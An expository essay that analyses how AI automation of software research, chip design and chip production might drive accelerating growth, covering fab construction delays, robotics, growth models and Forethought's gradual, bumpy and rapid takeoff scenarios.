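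Specialised industrial equipment can take over a year to arrive, so a chipmaker has to order it long before it knows how many chips customers will want. This made Wei cautious in 2026, when he said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real because TSMC was about to invest $52–56 billion, a budget it has since raised to $60–64 billion (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*). Robots that built fabs faster would reduce the risk of misjudging demand, since the company would not have to forecast so far ahead, but a mistake would still cost billions.

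### The work machines already do

In a modern fab, automatic carriers move wafers between the tools that process them. People mostly maintain the equipment, investigate faults and decide what to change.

Workers' pay is a small part of what a chip costs to make. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts equipment at about 35% of the cost, materials at 25%, and utilities and construction at 10–15% each. This leaves 10–20% for labour and maintenance together. If AI and robots did all of that work for free, the same money would buy only 11–25% more chips.

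However, this counts only the people who work at the fab. The price of a lithography machine includes the wages of the engineers who designed it, the technicians who assembled it and the people who made its lenses and lasers. Construction and materials also require much labour. Automating the whole supply chain could therefore make chips much cheaper, while automating the fab alone would lower their cost only a little. The transition in chip production depends mainly on automating the work of builders, installers, repair crews, toolmakers and miners.

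### What robots can do

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes as examples of what AI-controlled robots can do today with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also run robot arms and fly drones. These are real advances, but connecting tools in a chip factory is riskier than folding laundry, because a badly fitted gas line could be dangerous. Binder also gives no success rates. A more useful trial would have robots connect tools in a real clean room, with researchers recording how many connections the robots finish in a shift, how many leak and how often a person has to step in.

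Binder argues that robot hardware has been good enough for decades and that the missing part is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI system with the same skill should be able to as well.

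This is a good argument that robots could eventually do most physical work, but it doesn't show how soon AI will be able to control them well enough. Binder assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and he says current systems are not close to that. Forethought also notes that AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics.

AI could take over part of the work before robots are ready. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe a first phase in which AI directs human labour. For example, an AI system could look through a technician's camera, diagnose a faulty pump and explain how to repair it. Less experienced people could then do skilled jobs, which would ease a shortage of specialists. But people would still have to do the physical work, even if their expertise were no longer needed. If there were too few technicians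 for the repairs, more AI advice would make almost no difference.

### Why this transition would be the slowest

Forethought ranks chip production last for suddenness partly because there is little data to learn from, but some jobs offer more data than others. If TSMC's 20 new plants were all as large as the one described above, they would contain about two million connections, enough to give a robot plenty of practice. But they would provide only 20 examples of bringing a whole plant into production, each lasting a year or two. AI could therefore learn to install tools long before it could work out why a new plant was producing too many faulty chips.

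Old fabs would also slow the handover. Suppose robots run every new fab but nobody refits the old ones, and total capacity doubles every three years. The share of capacity in robot-run fabs would take about nine and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. If capacity doubled every year, it would take a little over three years. Refitting old fabs would speed this up, but a company might not want to interrupt production while its chips were in high demand.

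The first robot-built fabs would also be slow to reach full output. Suppose a fab takes 30 months to build and 18 months to ramp up. If robots cut the building time to six months but the ramp-up took as long as before, the fab would still reach full output 24 months after the decision to build, down from 48.

Robots may need more than six months to build a working fab. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which was built in 168 days, and suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months. A car factory doesn't need a clean room or lithography machines, so it is a better guide to how fast robots could build the shell of a fab than a working one.

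### Moving existing chips to AI

AI companies can get more chips without waiting for new fabs if chipmakers make fewer chips for phones, cars and other products. Chipmakers can shift this capacity to AI chips quickly, but only once.

Suppose AI gets 25% of the world's advanced chip output. Raising its share to 50% doubles the supply, and raising it to 100% doubles it again. After these two doublings there is nothing left to move. The table assumes that the share doubles every year while total output grows by 20%:

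| Year | Total output | AI's share | Output for AI | Growth in output for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% | 25 | |
| 1 | 120 | 50% | 60 | 2.4× |
| 2 | 144 | 100% | 144 | 2.4× |
| 3 | 173 | 100% | 173 | 1.2× |

In year 3, growth falls from 140% to 20%. To keep it at 140%, AI and robots would have to make total chip output double almost five times as fast as before. This is one of Forethought's reasons for expecting the initial speed-up to be smallest in chip production.

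The speed-up in chip production would depend heavily on when robots took over, and it might be large if they did so late enough. Robots that took over in year 2 could achieve an extraordinary expansion and still produce no speed-up for AI, whereas the same expansion in year 10, after seven years of 20% growth, would be a nearly fivefold speed-up.

TSMC can probably double its output of AI chips less than twice by switching production from other chips. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Smartphones brought in 21% and cars 4% (Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026)). If revenue is a fair guide to output and all high-performance computing were AI, switching everything else to AI would increase the supply of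 AI chips by only 47%, or just over half a doubling. The actual increase would be somewhat larger because high-performance computing includes other kinds of computing.

So far TSMC has not needed to cut production for its other customers. Its smartphone revenue grew 10% from the previous quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing grew 22%. The company is also converting some of its equipment from an older manufacturing process to a newer one that is in higher demand, but the number of older tools it can convert is also limited.

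### The case for an industrial explosion

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth driven by robots that build more robots and factories. If twice as many robots can build twice as much, the production process itself doesn't slow growth as long as raw materials last. Today, an extra factory is of little use without extra workers to staff it, and the number of human workers can't be multiplied in this way.

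Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He removes the need for human labour, adds the cost of robots and computing, and calculates how quickly the system could reproduce itself using existing methods. If all output were reinvested, physical output would double every nine to 14 months, after accounting for delays and harder mining.

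In this calculation, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. At Binder's central estimate of the computing power a brain needs, one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers, so the robot workforce would use few of the chips it helped to make.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a slower result from Epoch AI, in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in just over two and a half years. Growth in either result would be extremely fast by historical standards, but slower than the software loop could be.

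**Wartime factories** are the main precedent for a quick start. After the Second World War broke out, American car factories switched to making military aircraft. 80,000 Hours estimates that today's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to 1 billion human-sized robots if they switched in the same way.

This is a good reason to think robots would not be scarce for long. Lithography machines would probably stay scarce for longer, because a car factory has neither the equipment nor the staff to make them. Even with a hundred million robots, chipmakers would have to wait for robots or people to build factories for the toolmakers, and then the tools. Conversion also works only while there are suitable factories left to convert, which is the same limit that applies to moving chips from phones to AI.

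**Robots that build robots** could keep growing after that. But Binder finds that an economy could not switch to its fastest rate of growth at once, because it has too few factories that make machinery and metals. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, electricity is the slowest essential industry to grow, taking about four years after full automation to double and roughly another two to double again, given realistic construction delays. A fully automated economy would therefore grow fast but not explosively for the first several years.

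Chips might take longer than Binder's tables suggest, because the tables average many kinds of production together and could hide a bottleneck at the most advanced fabs. When a reader raised this, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long waits by building more plants in advance. He doubted that chips would hold back growth but said he had not investigated the question in detail. Another reader suggested that it might be easy to scale up production of older kinds of chip but not extreme ultraviolet lithography.

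That distinction matters more for chip production than for the economy as a whole. The supply of steel, houses and robots might grow quickly using older chips, but the chips that train and run AI currently depend on the most advanced lithography.

Binder also leaves out waiting lists. He counts only the time it takes to build a machine, because he considers a long queue a sign of a temporary shortage. This is reasonable for estimating how fast an economy could grow in the long run, after toolmakers have expanded. During the transition, though, the queue would be one of the main things delaying new fabs.

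Some tasks might also remain impossible for robots. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining task. This argument holds if the remaining task is easy to learn. If the task were repairing lithography machines, a displaced office worker might need years of training, though AI instructions could shorten the training.

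### How much the waiting matters

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder gives a formula for how a delay limits growth:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

Here *a* is the yearly growth rate that factories would achieve if everything they made were useful at once, *τ* is the delay in years, and *g* is the growth rate they actually achieve. The delay reduces growth because today's new factories come from the smaller stock of factories that existed when their construction began. The formula gives these doubling times:

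| Doubling time without a delay | With a three-year delay | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.2 months | 11 months | 5.5 months |

The factories in the second row are ten times as productive as those in the first, but with a three-year delay, growth is only about 2.6 times as fast. Also cutting the delay to one year doubles that speed. An AI system trying to expand chip production could therefore gain a lot by finding a quicker way to build and start up fabs, even if the finished fabs were no more productive.

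Biology shows that very short doubling times are physically possible. 80,000 Hours points out that a fruit fly can build a copy of itself, including a small brain and a body that flies, in about a week. According to a reader comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, the total mass of a fruit fly population can double every one to three days. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week.

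Today's chipmaking could not come close to doubling every week. An advanced wafer takes about 90 days to pass through a fab, and Binder assumes that very capable AI could cut this to about 30. In an economy that doubled every week, everything else would grow almost 20-fold in those 30 days. Fruit flies grow from food that is already around them, while a fab needs tools and very pure materials from many other factories. The flies are still evidence that some future technology might reproduce very quickly. One candidate is manufacturing with atomic precision, which Davidson and MacAskill place in the last phase of the industrial explosion. AI would first have to invent it and then build the first plants with slower machines.

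## How a change in one loop could set off the others

If software improved enormously within a year, the resulting AI might soon take over chip design and chip production and find ways to shorten their lags. This is the main exception to Forethought's ranking.

Feedback between areas already exists. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips power better tools for designing chips. But people have done most of the design work, which limits the gains from faster tools. AI could do far more of that work itself.

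Forethought expects that as the quick gains from software ran out, companies would turn to chip designs that existing fabs can print and look for faster ways to build fabs.

### What a software surge would have to achieve

Five things have to be true for a surge in software to speed up progress in chips soon afterwards.

To speed up chip work much, AI software would need to improve a long way on existing chips. If returns to software research are below 1, or experiments need too much compute, the surge in software progress will end early, leaving AI only a little better at chip work than before.

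**The gains make AI better at chip work.** Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate at narrow tasks, such as improving algorithms, than across the board. This is a serious objection to this claim for process research and factories, but a weaker one for circuit design, which is much like coding.

**Chip companies let AI do the work.** An AI laboratory controls its own code, but the chip industry is spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any essential supplier could delay the change. The potential profit would give these companies a strong reason to cooperate. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing a knowledge worker's job. But those earnings would fall as AI workers became plentiful, and without robots an extra chip might eventually earn less than it cost.

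AI might shorten the physical waits in chip production by finding a manufacturing process with fewer steps or a faster way to start up a fab. But Ord notes practical limits to how quickly a new generation of faster chips can appear, especially when it needs a new manufacturing method. Progress in chips has also required increasing amounts of both capital and labour, and AI workers would replace only the labour.

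**The new chips may arrive after the software gains run out.** Suppose a surge in software progress lasts 12 months, and AI becomes able to redesign chips in month 6. If design takes three months and manufacturing and installation take nine, the new chips reach data centres in month 18, six months after the surge ends. Even if AI could design the chips in a day, they would arrive in month 15. For them to arrive before the surge ends, AI would also have to speed up manufacturing.

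If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 33%. They aren't independent, because a larger surge in software would make most of the others more likely. A sudden handover of circuit design also requires only the first three premises, since AI can replace designers without shortening any physical delays. The exception is therefore most convincing for circuit design and least convincing for chip production, which also needs robots.

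### What software needs from chips

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, more AI researchers and larger training runs. More efficient software can partly make up for having fewer chips, but less so for experiments nearly as large as the leading model.

Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of compute. A software surge on a fixed stock of chips would therefore happen under conditions AI research has not faced before. If the surge stalled, more chips might restart it.

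AI companies also use their revenue to buy chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading companies have increased their compute by about 3–4× a year and their revenue by about 4–5×. At the midpoints of these ranges, each doubling of compute went with 1.2 doublings of revenue:

ln 4.5 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 1.2

A company in this position can afford to double its compute again with money left over, as long as chip prices don't rise. But some of the extra revenue came from better software, so more chips alone would probably earn less.

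If this economic loop were strong enough, AI could keep accelerating without any improvement in algorithms. AI companies would spend their growing revenue on more chips, use them to train better models, and earn more revenue as a result. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, which is reasonable because each cycle has to wait for customers to pay for AI and suppliers to build the chips.

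### When growth becomes explosive

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these effects into one economic model. The other two authors of this National Bureau of Economic Research working paper are Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. They call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising until, in the model, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens if two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns:

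- **Technological feedback:** better software and chips increase the supply of AI labour for research on both.
- **Economic feedback:** higher output pays for more research and more computing power.

A simplified version with only the technological feedback shows how the condition works. Let *f* be the share of research tasks in an area that AI does. As in the formula used earlier to define the transition, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by *f*%. Let *d* be the number of times research effort must double for the technology to double once, which measures diminishing returns. So 1% more AI labour improves the technology by *f*/*d*%.

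Software (S) and hardware (H) both add to the supply of AI labour, because the same money runs more AI workers when either improves. If 1% more AI labour eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1%, growth is explosive:

*f*<sub>S</sub>/*d*<sub>S</sub> + *f*<sub>H</sub>/*d*<sub>H</sub> > 1

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that *d* is about 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. The condition becomes *f*<sub>S</sub> + 5*f*<sub>H</sub> > 1, so automating one task in hardware research counts as much as automating five in software research.

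| Software research done by AI | Hardware research done by AI | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 0% | 20% | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 50% | 10% | 1.0 | At the threshold |
| 50% | 5% | 0.75 | Not explosive |
| 80% | 10% | 1.3 | Explosive |

Software research alone needs full automation to reach the threshold, while hardware research alone needs only 20%.

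The full model adds economic feedback, which lowers the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 13%, software and hardware research would supply 0.78 of the total in the simplified condition, and the rest of the economy would supply about 0.22.

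According to the column, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another five percentage points brings the economy to the threshold for explosive growth. A slow, even handover of tasks could therefore produce an abrupt change in growth.

### How reliable is the hardware estimate?

The estimate of 0.2 reflects the extraordinary history of computer chips. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about 4.8 doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment, and 1/4.8 is about 0.2. (80,000 Hours also describes this as a fivefold increase for each doubling of investment, but its own figures imply about 27-fold.)

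Future returns may be lower. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues also started from about five doublings, then adjusted the figure:

1. People's thinking might account for only 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces the figure to 3.
2. Better chips can also train more capable AI, which might double it to 6.
3. The easiest improvements are already gone, which reduces it to perhaps 4.
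4. Chip specialists think the current technology is approaching fundamental limits, which reduces it further, though Davidson and colleagues still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

The threshold for hardware research alone depends heavily on this figure. With three doublings instead of five, AI would have to do 33% of the work instead of 20%, and with two it would have to do half.

The model also treats hardware research as one activity. Much of the historical gain came from making transistors smaller, which depends on process research and lithography, while AI has made most progress in circuit design. If AI did 20% of hardware research, all of it in circuit design, the returns could be much lower than the historical average. A smaller discrepancy is that the column puts the effect of automating a hardware task at about ten times that of automating a task in producing final goods, while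 the paper puts it at five times.

### The six-year simulation and bottlenecks

In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output reaches infinity within six years. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1.0 and hardware 0.25, so automating even a little hardware research pushes the total well past the threshold.

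How far the total exceeds 1 matters a great deal. In a version of the model with only one technology and the same starting growth rate, growth would take 25 times as long to become infinite with a total of 1.01 as with a total of 1.25. According to the column, growth just above the threshold might take many decades to become infinite.

The six-year result also leaves out several things that would slow growth.

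**Some tasks still need people.** The simulation leaves out the weak links described earlier, which make extra AI labour less useful the more of it there is. Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research tasks, but 1% more AI labour raises research effort by only 0.1% instead of 0.2%. The total in the simplified condition falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although AI does as many tasks as before. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect.

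**Research is hard to divide.** In growth models of this kind, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible once automation has created an enormous number of AI researchers, because it becomes harder to find separate, useful tasks for them all. The paper still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

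Feedback takes time, but the model sets no minimum length for a turn of the loop. If it did, Ord's theorem would rule out infinite output at any date, so the six-year result is better read as a forecast of extremely fast growth.

The model could, however, be too cautious. Ord points out that it measures AI progress by efficiency, which increases the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. AI could also become better at research than any person, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

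### Why a strong loop can still be slow

The five-to-one advantage of hardware research measures the strength of a loop, not its speed. It describes how much progress comes from extra research and leaves out how long anyone has to wait for the resulting chips. Ord combines strength and speed in one formula:

doubling time = time per turn ÷ log₂(gain per turn)

For example, suppose software improves by 20% every three months, while chips improve eightfold every two years:

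| | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time per turn | 3 months | 24 months |
| Gain per turn | 1.2× | 8× |
| Doubling time | 11.4 months | 8 months |
| Total gain after one year | 2.1× | none yet |
| Total gain after two years | 4.3× | 8× |

Anyone watching for the first year would conclude that only software mattered, but chips would be well ahead by the end of the second.

A very slow loop can also accelerate. Over most of history, more people could grow more food and invent better ways to farm, which allowed the population to grow further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The doubling to 3.2 billion, completed in 1960, took only 60 years, and the next took 40, even though each generation still needed decades to grow up.

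Neither the strength nor the speed of a loop determines how long its handover from people to AI takes. The loop that changes most suddenly may therefore contribute less to long-run growth than one that changes slowly.

### How loops combine and how far they can go

Two loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Davidson and colleagues add up the loops' returns, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If software had returns of 0.7 and chip technology 0.5, progress in either one alone would slow down, but their combined returns would be 1.2.

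Forethought therefore gives better odds of acceleration as it combines the loops:

| Loops driven by AI | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | about 10^18 |
| All three | about 90% | about 10^23 |

The separate odds of returns above 1 are 50% for software and 65% for chip technology. If these were independent, the chance that at least one had returns above 1 would already be 82.5%. Forethought's 75% is lower because the same problem could weaken both. For example, if research depends mostly on slow physical tests, extra intelligence will do little for either.

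The estimates of room for growth depend on quite different limits.

**Software** would first have to match the efficiency of human learning, which takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes here that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 operations to train, so closing that gap would be a 10^5-fold improvement. The remaining factor of 10^7 would come from learning more efficiently than people do, which is far more speculative.

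Chip technology could improve by a factor of about 100 with today's general approach, and by about 10^6 if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Most of that improvement would require replacing the current technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

Chip production could grow by a factor of about 10^5 using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of 10^9 by capturing all of the sun's output from space. This is the most distant limit, but reaching it would take an enormous amount of construction.

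Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year when Forethought made these estimates. At that pace, software alone would reach its limit after 12 years, and all three areas together would reach theirs after 23 years if they used energy captured on Earth. A more distant limit also gives progress longer to accelerate, so it can reach a higher top speed.

### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Forethought combines strength, time lags and limits into three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible.

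In the **gradual scenario**, progress starts to accelerate only after AI and robots have taken over chip production as well as software and chip technology. At first, progress is about as fast as it was in 2020–2024, because each round of growth has to wait for new fabs. It then speeds up until effective compute doubles within months or less.

In the **bumpy scenario**, software progress surges but slows after effective compute has risen about 1,000-fold, equivalent to three years of progress at the recent pace. The world then has much better AI but still has to wait for chips and factories. Progress later picks up again, somewhat slowly at first, and eventually becomes extremely fast.

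In the **rapid scenario**, software improvements raise effective compute at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI greatly shortens the lags in chip technology and chip production, so both accelerate sharply before software progress visibly slows. This scenario requires all five premises above to be true.

80,000 Hours describes a similar disagreement between two camps. People who expect a faster takeoff think algorithms will drive an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. Those who expect a slower one think chips and robots will matter most and that progress will accelerate over five to 20 years. The slower camp includes more economists, and the faster one more people from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science.

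The bumpy scenario could make both camps look right at different times. In its first few months, it would look just like the rapid scenario, with AI progress speeding up on existing chips. Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the three apart:

| Evidence | Gradual | Bumpy | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips | Little acceleration, even after AI does most of the research | A surge that fades after about a 1,000-fold gain | A surge that continues to a million-fold gain or more |
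| Main source of AI progress | More and better chips | Software, then chips after a slower period | Software, then all three areas without a pause |
| Time to build a fab and reach full output | Stays in years for a long time | Still years when software slows down | Falls sharply while software is still surging |

The first row could provide the earliest warning. A laboratory could give AI researchers a fixed amount of compute and record how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. If each doubling took less time than the last, the gradual scenario would become much less likely. If doublings took longer even as the AI workforce grew, a large software surge would be unlikely without more chips.

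We need data on chips to tell the bumpy scenario from the rapid one before software progress slows. Claims about faster design tools are a poor guide. Wang traces a series of such tools back to automatic circuit checking in the 1980s. Each made particular steps easier, but the record doesn't show how much faster hardware development as a whole became, because the chips, teams and standards also changed. Wang adds that AI agents have not yet been shown to deliver working chips.

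A better test would measure the time that chips of similar difficulty take to get from first specification to installation in a data centre. If the total fell only because AI had made design faster, the bumpy scenario would remain likely. If manufacturing and installation also got faster while software progress was still speeding up, that would be much stronger evidence for the rapid scenario.
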